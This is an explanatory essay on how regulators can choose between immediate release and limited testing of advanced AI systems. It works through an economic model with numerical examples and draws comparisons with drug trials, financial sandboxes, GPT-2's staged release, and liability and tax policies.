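# Testing advanced AI before release or releasing it at once: how regulators can choose

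## The decision: release, test or withdraw

For most of the short history of advanced AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, developers alone have decided whether to release them to the public. A government that wants a say in that decision has to weigh fairly clear benefits against harms that are much harder to estimate. By the time a system is ready, its developer can show what it does and customers can say what they would pay for it. But some of the harms depend on how other people will use the system, some take years to appear, and the people who know the technology best disagree about how serious they will be.

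Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, base an economic theory of the regulator's choice on these two difficulties, uncertainty and disagreement. Their example of disagreement is a split among winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about AI's threat to humanity, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such worries as overblown. On uncertainty, they quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who thinks the risks are real and that the only proper way to address them is "to ship product and learn". In effect, this policy is to release the system and use the public's experience as the test. Guerreiro and colleagues argue instead for a two-stage policy, in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited test, and then uses the test result to choose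 between wide release and withdrawal.

### What each choice costs if it is wrong

A regulator reviewing a finished AI system can allow its release to everyone, allow its release to a few people, or refuse. If the system is already out, the regulator can order the developer to withdraw it. Each of these decisions can be wrong in a quite different way.

Immediate release means making a system available to the whole public without the regulator first requiring a limited test. If the system turns out to be dangerous, the harm grows with the number of users. The total also depends on reversibility, the degree to which withdrawing the system ends the harm. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) therefore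 counts a one-off loss against open-weight release, in addition to any ordinary misuse.

A mistaken refusal deprives the public of the benefits of a safe system. This error is hard to see because nobody ever uses the system, and people tend to remember the refusals that proved right. The standard example is Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. As the FDA recounts in *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, she refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. With AI, a refusal may even make the public less safe. Commey points out that a state agency or a well-funded criminal group can steal a withheld model or find a foreign equivalent, while the small organisations that have to defend themselves often can do neither.

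A limited test has its own risks, though it looks like the prudent middle course. It exposes some people to the harm and keeps the benefits from everyone else while it runs. A falsely clean result leaves the regulator more confident that a harmful system is safe. The test also needs real limits. While Kelsey's review was still pending, thalidomide's American distributor supplied the drug to roughly 20,000 patients, some of them pregnant, in what it called clinical trials.

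Finally, withdrawal can come too late to stop the harm. Regulators may also withdraw a system that was harmless, which does the same harm as mistakenly refusing its release and also disrupts people who had come to rely on it.

The decision also depends on who is harmed. External harm falls on people other than the system's user and developer, as when a fraudster generates a fake video of a company director to trick an employee into sending money. Internal harm falls on the user. Guerreiro and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people who rely on language models may later have weaker memory and be less engaged with their own work. Economists call such a harm an internality when the user fails to take it into account. People can avoid internal harm by declining the product, so informed customers already do part of the regulator's job by refusing to buy a harmful product or paying less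 for it. This check fails when customers overlook the harm, and it doesn't apply to external harm, which people suffer whether or not they buy the product.

### Beta tests, red teams and stages

A beta test gives a system to a limited number of real users to learn about its harms before anyone decides on wider release. In red-teaming, experts attack or probe the system to find dangerous behaviour without exposing ordinary users to it. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which a "red team" played the adversary. Skilled attackers can establish whether a model will help them break into a server if they try hard enough, but not how many ordinary people will try, or how six months of daily use affects a teenager. Guerreiro and colleagues discuss both methods but model only the beta test, to keep the theory simple.

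Staged release is a looser idea than a beta test. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes it as releasing a system gradually over a predetermined period, with time set aside between stages for monitoring and research into harms. The main difference is that the schedule is set in advance, so the next stage goes ahead unless something stops it, whereas a beta test, at least on paper, leaves the later decision open.

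The stages can also expand either the group of users or the kind of access they have. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version in which the group of users grows. A few selected businesses first get access to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can update or shut down every instance if a problem appears. In another version, the developer first offers the model over the internet and publishes the weights later. Only the first version resembles a beta test, because publishing the weights gives up control permanently. Weights can also get out before the developer plans to release them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and intended to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked after 12 days, as Solaiman recounts.

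### Two things called a sandbox

"Sandbox" can mean either of two policies with opposite effects on developers. Guerreiro and colleagues use it to mean a cap on the number of people to whom a developer may supply its system, which burdens a developer that could otherwise have launched freely. It can also mean relaxing the rules for firms that take part, which helps a firm that the law would otherwise have kept off the market or slowed down.

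The original regulatory sandbox combined restriction with relaxation. In *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, proposed a "safe space" in which businesses could test new products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". A firm with no licence could get a restricted one that covered only its test, which limited its access to customers but also lowered the entry requirements. For firms that already had a licence, the FCA offered to relax the rules, either by waiving particular ones or by writing a letter promising no enforcement action over the test. However, the FCA kept the right to close a trial, and the letters did not protect a firm from claims by its own customers. In one of the FCA's examples, a limited number of consumers would receive investment advice from an algorithm, and a human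 adviser would review each recommendation before any money moved.

The FCA's scheme also differs in who makes the final decision. The firm reports on its test, the FCA reviews the report, and the firm then decides whether to offer the product more widely, though a firm on a restricted licence must still ask the FCA to lift the restrictions. Guerreiro and colleagues cite financial sandboxes as a precedent for their mechanism, but this arrangement is some way from a policy in which the regulator reads the result and orders release or withdrawal.

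Engineers also use "sandbox" in a different sense. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the regulatory sandbox from the technical sandbox, an environment for running experiments and evaluations on a system outside the formal legal framework. A technical sandbox need not involve the public and gives no relief from any rule. A proposal for an "AI sandbox" is therefore vague unless it specifies whether the scheme restricts access, relaxes rules, or does both.

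### What a test result is worth

The case for testing first rests on the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns something first. A made-up example with two outcomes shows how this works.

Suppose a regulator thinks a new system has a 60% chance of being harmless and a 40% chance of being harmful. Releasing it to everyone would bring society a gain of 100 units if it is harmless and a net loss of 200 if it is harmful. The expected result is a loss of 20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200), so without more information the regulator should refuse release, which yields zero. Now suppose a test always reveals whether the system is harmful. The regulator can then release it only if it is harmless, for an expected gain of 60. The test therefore improves the expected outcome by 60, and it is worth running only if the harm to test users and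 the benefits everyone else misses in the meantime total no more than 60.

The test is valuable only because its result might change what the regulator does. If even the bad version did more good than harm, the regulator would release the system either way, and the test would be worth nothing for this decision. The test's value also depends on its quality. Suppose harmless systems always pass, but the test catches only half of the harmful ones. Acting on its results then yields 20 on average instead of 60. If it catches only a quarter, the average drops to zero, because the harm from the systems it misses cancels the gain from the harmless ones.

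Altman's position has some merit here, because releasing a system to everyone also produces information, probably more of it and sooner than a test would. The harm done in learning this way may be small enough to accept if problems show up quickly and withdrawing the system really ends them. It is harder to accept when problems show up slowly or the release cannot be undone, because the whole population has been exposed rather than a small test group.

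### From drug trials to GPT-2

Medicine has the oldest and strictest version of testing before release. A company must give the FDA animal and toxicity data before it starts clinical trials, which proceed in numbered phases. According to the FDA, Phase 3 supplies most of the safety data because its studies are larger and longer than earlier ones, and so more likely to reveal rare or slow side effects. About 25–30% of drugs get through this phase. Phase 4 follows several thousand more patients after approval, so even in medicine the regulator keeps learning about a product after it goes on sale.

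British officials deliberately borrowed this model for finance. In March 2015 the UK Government's Chief Scientific Adviser published *FinTech Futures*, a review of financial technology that called the clinical trial a "key mechanism" that finance could adopt. New products would go to real customers under an agreed protocol, with ethical approval, a provisional licence and close oversight. The Chancellor took up the idea in that month's Budget and handed it to the FCA, according to the UK Government's *Science advice driving innovation* (2025). The FCA published its plan in November 2015 and opened for applications in June 2016.

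The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives the first-year figures. Across two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to test. Restricted licences capped the volume of business in a test, and every firm needed a plan for closing its test down at any point. Around 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, whereas 25–30% of drugs get through phase 3. The comparison is rough, since the FCA had already turned away two-thirds of applicants and many firms were testing whether customers wanted the product. Still, a test that nearly everyone passes works more as a route to market than as a filter, which is consistent with the FCA's stated aim of promoting competition. Sandboxes nonetheless spread quickly, and Buscemi and colleagues count more than 70 jurisdictions with them by the early 2020s.

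In the early case in AI, a company limited a release on its own initiative. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs. Citing the danger of malicious use, OpenAI held back the full model and published a much smaller one. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The term "staged release" came in May, when, as MIT Technology Review reported, the company revised its decision to withhold the full version. OpenAI released four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the purpose was to leave time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the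 models grew.

This was an unusual test because its public stages limited the size of the model, not the number of users. OpenAI shared the larger models early with selected research partners, but anyone could download the smaller ones. OpenAI therefore had to infer the dangers of a large model partly from how people used a weaker one. In August it acknowledged that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plan to publish the largest one. It could still have cancelled that release, but it could not have withdrawn the models people had already downloaded.

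OpenAI published mixed findings with the final release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the largest model scored 6.91 against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to go ahead. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company judged too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. By then other developers had released larger models, so holding GPT-2 back any longer would have achieved little.

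Critics objected more to how OpenAI handled GPT-2's release than to its caution. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but thought the release strategy could have been much better and objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) noted that outside researchers struggle to evaluate a model they cannot fully see. It also gave an example of the benefits that withholding a model can delay. Once GPT-2 was out, a doctor from Imperial College London took only 24 hours to turn it into a tool for writing scientific abstracts.

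The more lasting objection is that OpenAI itself set the stages, chose the partners and judged the results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, should pick who gets early access, partly because researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their theory, many people found it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. GPT-2 was already an imperfect counterexample. The researchers themselves cite Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which the AI company Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Claude Mythos model. As with GPT-2, the developer set its own release stages, but in 2026 governments also began to help decide who gets a new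 model and when.

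## When a limited test beats immediate release

A government that can decide who gets a new AI system and when needs a way to choose which systems to hold back and how many people may try them in the meantime. Guerreiro and colleagues derive a rule for both choices from a small mathematical model. The reasoning is short enough to follow in full, but some of their simplifications matter a good deal.

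In the first version of the model, from November 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues assumed that any test, however small, would completely reveal a system's external harm. The best test was therefore as small as possible without being zero, which gives regulators no specific size to set. By March 2025 they had made the chance of learning something depend on the number of test users, and the current version, from May 2026, keeps that idea. The 2025 version also counted red-teaming as a kind of beta test, which was a poor fit because the downside of a test in the model is the net harm from letting the public use the system.

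### The model

A single developer has finished a system that N people could use. In the first period, the short run, the regulator allows m of them to use it, where m can be anything from 0 to N. In the second period, the long run, the regulator decides again using what it has learned. The first period has weight 1 − β and the second has weight β, so β is close to 1 if the test is brief and the system will be useful for a long time afterwards.

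The benefit per user, b, is what the system is worth to the person using it, minus the harm that person can expect to suffer from it. The expected external harm per user, h, is the harm that one person's use can be expected to do to everybody else. In the model, each user does a little harm to every member of the population, so h is that harm multiplied by the population size, N (plus a share for the developer, if it suffers too). The same system therefore does more harm per user in a larger country. On average, each person who uses the system adds b − h to society's total welfare in that period. Prices don't affect this total because they only move money from users to the developer.

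Both b and h are the regulator's estimates. The developer may well expect less harm, which affects what it would do without regulation, but Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs.

A test on m people produces information with probability (m/κ)^α. Here κ is the number of users at which information becomes certain, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the probability rises as m approaches κ. If α is 0.5, a test on a quarter of κ has a 50% chance of producing information, and a test on 1% of κ has a 10% chance. The test either yields a public result that changes everyone's estimates or yields nothing and leaves them unchanged. The information comes from people using the system, so releasing it to everyone is also the largest possible test.

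### Deriving the rule

In the second period, an informative test gives the regulator new estimates, b′ and h′. The regulator should release the system to everyone if b′ is at least h′, and withdraw it otherwise. Partial release is never better than both full release and withdrawal, because every user adds the same amount. If the test was uninformative, the regulator makes the same comparison with the original b and h.

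In the first period, if h is no greater than b, every extra user brings an immediate expected gain and may also improve the chance of learning something useful. Limiting the release has no offsetting benefit, so the regulator should release the system to everyone at once.

If h is greater than b, every first-period user costs society h − b on average. Without new information the regulator would not release the system in the second period either. The only thing the test can buy is the discovery that the system is acceptable after all, and the expected total from a test on m people is

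−(1 − β)(h − b)m + β(m/κ)^α × N × E[max(b′ − h′, 0)].

The first term is the cost of the test. In the second term, E stands for the expected value, and max(b′ − h′, 0) is the gain per user if the result favours release, or zero if the regulator withdraws the system. Guerreiro and colleagues combine the costs and gains into a single ratio, which they call the information benefit-cost ratio:

Λ = [β/(1 − β)] × E[max(b′ − h′, 0)] / (h − b).

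Dividing the total by (1 − β)(h − b) leaves ΛN(m/κ)^α − m. This is largest when one more test user adds exactly as much as he or she costs, that is, when (αΛN/κ)(m/κ)^(α−1) = 1. Solving for m gives the size of the best test:

m = κ × min{[αΛN/κ]^(1/(1−α)), 1}.

The formula is capped at 1 because a test on κ people is certain to produce information, and more users would only add harm. It never gives zero because, with α below 1, the first few users raise the chance of learning very steeply. In this model, some test therefore always beats an outright ban, provided there is some chance that the result would favour release.

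The two-stage policy is to release at once if h is at most b, and otherwise to test on m people and then release or withdraw according to b′ and h′.

### Why a small fault can still justify withdrawal

An informative test reduces the regulator's uncertainty about a system's fault but does not remove it, and the remaining uncertainty counts against release. Guerreiro and colleagues treat the fault as a distance from zero in either direction, as when a content filter blocks too much or too little, and make harm proportional to the square of the fault. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so expected harm after a test has two parts, one from the estimated fault and one from the remaining uncertainty about it.

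Suppose that after a test, the fault is equally likely to be 5 or −3, and the external harm per user is the square of the fault. The harm is then either 25 or 9, which averages 17. If the benefit is 10 per user, the regulator should withdraw the system. An official who used only the best estimate of the fault, which is 1, would calculate a harm of 1 and wrongly conclude that release was justified.

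If a further test could narrow the range to between 0 and 2, with both ends equally likely, expected harm would fall to 2 and the system could be released. The model has only two periods, so it can't include that second test. In the model, the regulator sometimes withdraws a system mainly because it still doesn't know enough, whereas a real regulator might reasonably extend the test.

### A worked example

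Suppose the population is one million and use of the AI is certain to produce information only if everyone uses it, so N = κ = 1,000,000. The benefit b is 10 per user. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the external harm is 5 per user and a 20% chance that it is 50, so the expected harm h is 14. Suppose also that α and β are both 0.5 and that an informative test reveals the true harm.

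Since 14 is more than 10, the regulator should not simply release the system. Society loses 4 on average for each first-period user. If the test is informative, there is an 80% chance that the regulator releases the system, gaining 5 per user, and a 20% chance that it withdraws the system, gaining nothing. The average gain is 4, so Λ = (0.5/0.5) × 4/4 = 1. The best test has 1,000,000 × (0.5 × 1 × 1)² = 250,000 users.

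The loss from those users is 0.5 × 4 × 250,000 = 500,000 in the first period. The test has a 50% chance of producing information worth 0.5 × 4 × 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 in the second period, so its expected benefit is 1,000,000. Subtracting the first-period loss leaves a net value of 500,000.

A ban and immediate release are both worth 0. Immediate release loses 2,000,000 in the first period but gains 2,000,000 in the second, because it is certain to produce information and the regulator can withdraw the system if it proves harmful. If release were irreversible, the expected loss would be 4,000,000.

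Now let κ be 100,000, so that a tenth of the population is enough to be sure of learning something. The term in square brackets becomes 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5, whose square exceeds the cap, so the best test has exactly 100,000 users. The test loses 200,000 in the first period and gains 2,000,000 in the second, for a net value of 1,800,000. This is more than three times the value of the previous test, with fewer than half as many users.

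The table below varies two of the inputs and keeps the others fixed. In every row a ban is worth 0.

| Chance that the harm is 50 | κ | Best number of first-period users | Value of that choice | Value of immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 (immediate release) | 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 15% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 20% | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
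| 30% | 1,000,000 | about 42,000 | about 180,000 | −2,500,000 |
| 20% | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,800,000 | 0 |

In the 15% row, the best "test" includes the entire population, even though the expected harm of 11.75 per user exceeds the benefit. The regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period because of what it will learn. This is roughly Sam Altman's policy of shipping the product to learn from it, and in this example it is the right policy whenever the chance of serious harm is between about 11% and 16%.

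A larger β strengthens the case for immediate release. With the original 20% chance of serious harm, a β of 0.9 gives the first period only a tenth of the weight and raises Λ to 9, and the best test again covers everybody. This argument no longer holds if the regulator can learn just as much from a small group. With κ at 100,000 and β at 0.9, a test on 100,000 people is worth 3,560,000, compared with 3,200,000 for immediate release. Much of the dispute between "test first" and "ship and learn" therefore depends on how many users it takes to find out what a system does.

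### Products that look beneficial skip the test

In this model, the regulator orders a limited test only when it expects immediate release to do more harm than good. Uncertainty alone never leads it to delay a product. With the numbers above, it allows immediate release of any system with less than a one-in-nine chance of being seriously harmful.

Discussing the first version of the theory in Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Rebelo suggested exempting systems close to the status quo from testing. He compared testing every algorithm to running a new clinical trial because an aspirin had changed colour. Under the 2026 rule, a system's novelty no longer matters in itself, and a very novel system will skip the test if its benefits are large enough. If b rises from 10 to 20 in the worked example, the regulator should release the system at once, despite a 20% chance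 that each user causes society a net harm of 30.

In the model, full release makes sense because it brings the expected gain immediately. The regulator also learns at least as much from it as from a limited test, and can still withdraw the system if the results are bad.

*Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* (Pearce, Hee and colleagues, 2018) works out the best trial for a haemophilia treatment that already looked worthwhile, assuming that nobody learns anything after approval and nobody reverses it. The treatment's expected benefit was worth $96,000 per patient, against an extra cost of about $61,000. On the paper's assumptions, approving it immediately for 4,000 patients would have been worth about $140 million. Running a trial of 46 patients first was the best policy, worth $141 million in total. The trial was the only chance to catch a mistake, so it was worth running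 even though a mistake looked unlikely. The gain was small, though, and a conventional trial of 268 patients would have cut the total to $109 million.

Another problem is that Guerreiro and colleagues add up expected gains and losses without giving extra weight to avoiding a disaster. With a 10% chance of serious harm and κ at 100,000, immediate release is worth 2,500,000 and a test on 100,000 people is worth 2,275,000, so the rule favours release. But if the system turns out to be harmful, society loses 20,000,000 in the first period under immediate release and only 2,000,000 under the test. Testing first therefore gives up 9% of the expected value to cut the worst loss by 90%. Many sensible officials would accept that trade, as would most people who buy insurance. The threshold at h = b is best read as the rule for a regulator that doesn't mind risk, and a more cautious one would start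 testing earlier.

### How quickly a test teaches

The size of the best test depends heavily on the assumed learning curve, (m/κ)^α, and Guerreiro and colleagues don't estimate α or κ for any real system. Statisticians have worked on a similar problem for much longer, and their results look rather different. According to *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, many authors over about 50 years have proposed choosing a trial's size based on how many future patients stand to benefit.

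Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, studied companies that try two versions of an advertisement or web page on some of their customers and then give the better one to the rest. They found that the most profitable test size grows roughly with the square root of the number of customers, so doubling the number of customers increases it by about 40%. Under the formula of Guerreiro and colleagues, with α at 0.5 and b, h and κ held fixed, doubling the population quadruples the test size until the test reaches κ and stops growing.

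The gap comes from how people learn in the two models. In Feit and Berman's model, each extra customer makes an average slightly more precise, and eventually the added precision rarely changes which version wins. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a test either succeeds or fails, and a success is worth twice as much when twice as many people are waiting for the result. Neither model is obviously right for AI. A survey of whether a chatbot makes people lonelier would behave like the first, while waiting for somebody to discover that a coding assistant leaks passwords is closer to the second.

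Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, asked which test sizes someone can rule out while knowing almost nothing about the effects in advance. They found that testing more than a third of the population is never worthwhile when there are two options and the test splits its users evenly between them. The best test size approaches a third only when the difference between the options is tiny compared with the noise in the data, and it shrinks as the difference becomes clearer. The 250,000 users in the worked example are within this limit, but the 500,000 in the fifth row of the table exceed it.

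The limit doesn't strictly apply to the regulator's problem. In Kawato and Sakaguchi's set-up, only people outside the test benefit from its result, whereas in Guerreiro and colleagues' model everyone comes back in the second period. Still, when a formula implies exposing half a country to a system believed to be harmful, its assumptions deserve checking, starting with the learning curve. Kawato and Sakaguchi also show how much the best test size can depend on a single guess. In one of their examples, with a population of 500 and a rule that minimises the worst-case loss, the best test shrinks from 100 people to 24 when the largest effect considered possible rises from 1 to 10.

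With α below 1, the formula always recommends some test because the first few users are the most informative. But information need not have diminishing returns. As *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984, in an apparently general setting, that a very small amount of information can have no marginal value. In that case, its value must rise at an increasing rate for a while. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure of the amount of information always gives diminishing returns, while another almost never does.

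Increasing returns to testing are easy to imagine with AI. Investigators can't infer a pattern from one user who becomes delusional after months of talking to a chatbot, and they may need dozens of cases. If α is 2 in the worked example, so that the chance of learning rises slowly at first and then faster, every limited test loses money. A test on 250,000 people would cost the same 500,000 but would have only a one-in-sixteen chance of producing information, so its expected benefit would be only 125,000. The regulator's best options are to ban the system or release it to everyone, both worth 0. When κ is 100,000, setting α to 2 makes no difference, because the regulator runs the full test on 100,000 people either way. The value of α matters most when learning requires a large share of the population, which is also when testing is most expensive.

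### Fixed costs, other developers and the number of users

Guerreiro and colleagues leave out any fixed cost of testing, such as designing the study, recruiting users and paying people to analyse the results. They acknowledge in a footnote that including one would create a group of systems that the regulator neither releases nor tests. Suppose that a fixed cost takes 200,000 off the value of every test. With a 20% chance of serious harm and κ at 1,000,000, the test is still worth running, and its best size is still 250,000, because a fixed cost doesn't change the value of adding one more user. With a 30% chance of serious harm, the test was worth only about 180,000 before the fixed cost, so the regulator should drop it and keep the system off the market.

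Pearce and colleagues included a fixed trial cost of $1 million in their haemophilia example. On their assumptions, it is better not to run a trial when the population is small enough, because too few future patients would benefit from the result to repay that cost. For AI, a fixed cost probably matters little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of potential users, but it could matter a lot for a specialised tool with a few thousand, where requiring an expensive test might amount to a ban.

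The assumption of a single developer is harder to defend. It makes a ban worth exactly zero, because keeping the system off the market prevents both its harms and its benefits. With several developers, people who can't get one system will use another, so some of the harm will happen anyway. The regulator should then count only the harm and benefit that release would add, which lowers both h and b. By the end of GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI was no longer the only developer with such a system.

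Test results are also more valuable when a developer has rivals. If what the regulator learns about one system applies equally to a second one with the same number of potential users, the gain from an informative test doubles. In the worked example, this raises Λ from 1 to 2 and the best test size from 250,000 people to all one million. Only the developer that supplies the test users bears the delay, but its competitor also gets the result. This unfairness can't arise in a model with one firm.

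In the 2026 model, the system's design is also fixed. In the 2023 version, the developer chose how novel to make the system, and Guerreiro and colleagues found that testing and approval alone still left the developer with an incentive to build one that was too risky.

The last assumption is that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so that a test on a tenth of the population does a tenth of the harm. This is reasonable for harms such as low-quality advice, where each user adds roughly the same small amount. It fits less well where users affect one another. Automated propaganda, for example, may do little harm when a few people use it but a great deal when everyone does. In the first version of the theory, total benefit and total external harm both rose with the square of the number of users. If the worked example's net loss rose the same way, a test on 250,000 people would have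 a net loss of 125,000 instead of 500,000, and the best test would grow to about 397,000 people and be worth about 945,000. Limited tests do better in this case, as long as a small group can still reveal harms that appear only at scale.

Harm can also depend on a handful of people. If the main danger is that somebody uses a model to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, one malicious user among the first thousand may be enough, and adding more ordinary users barely changes the risk. In an extreme case, the expected external harm in the worked example would be 14,000,000 in the first period however many people have the system. A test on 250,000 people would then carry the full harm with only a quarter of the benefits, for an expected total of −4,750,000. Even with κ at 100,000, a test on 100,000 people would have an expected total of −4,500,000. Releasing the system to everyone would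 break even, because each further user would add benefit and no harm. A limited test could still help against this kind of danger, but only if the regulator or the developer chose users carefully enough to exclude malicious ones.

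## Taxes, liability or limits on release

Most economists would suggest a tax on harm before a cap on users. The textbook version is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to bystanders, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that one of Pigou's examples was industrial smoke. A factory that has to pay for the damage from its smoke will clean up or cut production whenever that costs less than the damage, without the government telling it how. An AI developer would likewise decide how many people get its system and pay for the harm the system causes.

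A regulator can make developers pay for harm after it happens, through liability, or in advance, through a tax on expected harm. The tax for each user equals the harm the regulator expects that user to cause other people. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that neither works as reliably as a cap followed by conditional approval, but their conclusion depends on three assumptions about developers.

### Why developers release too much

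In the model, a developer bears either none of the external harm or only a single household's share. In the worked example, with a million people and an expected external harm of 14 per user, that share is 0.000014. The developer is a monopolist and charges the most that users will pay, so it collects the whole benefit of 10. Without regulation, it therefore releases the system to everyone and keeps selling it even if it turns out to be harmful.

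This premise fits awkwardly with the restricted release of Claude Mythos, which Guerreiro and colleagues present as an example of the voluntary testing their model predicts. With these numbers, a developer would volunteer for a test only if it expected each user to do more than 10 million units of harm. A real company also has to think about its reputation, lawsuits and future laws, and its staff may care about the public. A company that holds back for those reasons takes much more of the harm into account than the model assumes.

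The second premise is that developers are optimistic. They expect less harm than the regulator does, and they expect a test to persuade the regulator that they are right. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as an honest disagreement, in which both sides learn from test results but neither changes its mind just because the other disagrees. The researchers assume this optimism and don't measure it, though it seems plausible that people who think a technology is safe are more likely to build it.

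Developers' beliefs about risk are private. The regulator may know roughly how opinions vary across the industry, but it can't tell whether a particular developer puts the chance of serious harm at 20% or 5%.

### Charging for actual harm

If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, liability in the model leads the developer to make the choice the regulator would make. The developer collects the full benefit and pays for the full harm, so its profit equals the system's net value to society. In the worked example, where the harm is either 5 or 50 per user, the developer expects to pay 14 per user on revenue of 10, so it doesn't release the system to everyone. It tests the system on 250,000 people instead, as the regulator would have ordered.

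This result depends on the developer collecting the full benefit. Suppose a system is worth 10 to each user but sells for 6, and causes 8 of harm per user. Society gains 2 per user, but a developer that pays for all the harm would lose 2 per user, so it would not release the system. Many AI products are free or cheap compared with what they are worth to their users, so full liability could block some systems whose benefits exceed their harms.

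Now suppose the developer thinks the chance of serious harm is only 5%. It expects to pay 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.25 per user, which leaves an expected profit of 2.75. It releases the system to everyone, although the regulator expects a loss of 4 per user. The developer is liable for all the harm, but this doesn't deter it because it thinks serious harm is unlikely.

Courts could multiply the damages to compensate. With a multiple of 1.93, this developer would expect to pay 14 and would stop short of full release. But it would also owe about 9.66 per user if the test showed a harm of only 5, so it would have almost nothing to gain from a good result. It would therefore test on about 1,700 people, with a 4% chance of learning anything. Multiplying only the damages from the first period would avoid this problem, but the regulator would still have to know the developer's beliefs to choose the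 right multiple.

Liability can fail even when the developer's beliefs are correct, because companies can't always pay. Guerreiro and colleagues model limited liability by assuming that a developer never pays more than its revenue in the same period. In the example, it pays 5 if the harm is 5, but only 10 if the harm is 50. Its expected payment is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, so it expects a profit of 4 per user and releases the system to everyone. To deter this release, the law would have to collect at least 30 per user in the bad case, three times the developer's revenue.

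Large companies have other assets, and the government could require smaller ones to buy insurance. An insurer that shared the regulator's view of the risk would charge about 14 per user, and this premium would have the same effect as a tax on expected harm. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

Victims also have to connect their losses to a particular system. Someone who loses money to a fake video may never find out which model produced it, and the harm from a more polarised electorate is hard to value in money. In the example, if less than about 71% of the harm leads to payment, even a developer with correct beliefs and unlimited funds expects to pay less than 10 and releases the system to everyone.

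### Charging for expected harm

A tax on expected harm avoids some of these problems, because the regulator uses its own estimate and nobody has to trace the damage. In the example, the regulator charges 14 per user in the first period. The optimistic developer would lose 4 on each user, so it has no reason to release the system immediately. After an informative test, the regulator either lowers the tax to 5, and the developer sells the system, or raises the tax to 50, and the developer withdraws the system.

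The optimistic developer still runs too large a test. It thinks there is a 95% chance that the test will clear its system, while the regulator thinks the chance is 80%. The developer therefore expects the information to be worth 4.75 per potential user in the second period, compared with the regulator's 4, and tests on about 353,000 people instead of 250,000. The March 2025 version of the paper, by Guerreiro and colleagues, warned of this "excessive experimentation".

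The regulator could correct the error with a surcharge based on how much more the developer values the information. In the example, the surcharge would be 375,000 for a test on 250,000 people, or 1.5 per test user. But a developer that shared the regulator's view would owe no surcharge, so every developer would claim to share it. The optimistic developer would avoid the surcharge and get its larger test by pretending to be pessimistic.

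If the regulator can't find out what developers believe, it could charge them all the same tax rate. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best such policy has no tax in the second period if the system is worth releasing, and a tax equal to the full price if it isn't, which amounts to a ban. The first-period rate has to suit developers with different beliefs. If half put the chance of serious harm at 20% and half at 5%, the best rate is about 18.8 per user. This is higher than before because developers no longer expect to pay tax on an approved system. At that rate, the first group tests on about 206,000 people and the second on about 290,000.

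In this example, these errors reduce the tests' value only slightly. By the regulator's estimate, the test on 353,000 people is worth about 482,000, compared with 500,000 for the ideal test. With the single rate, both groups' tests are worth about 496,000. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that taxes generally fall short of the best outcome, but they don't estimate by how much.

The choice between a tax and a ban matters more when the regulator and the developer disagree more about the risk. If the regulator puts the chance of serious harm at 70%, its best test would involve only about 800 people and be worth about 10,600. Under a tax equal to the regulator's estimate of the harm, the optimistic developer would test on about 8,000 people, for an expected loss of about 39,000, so a ban would be better than the tax.

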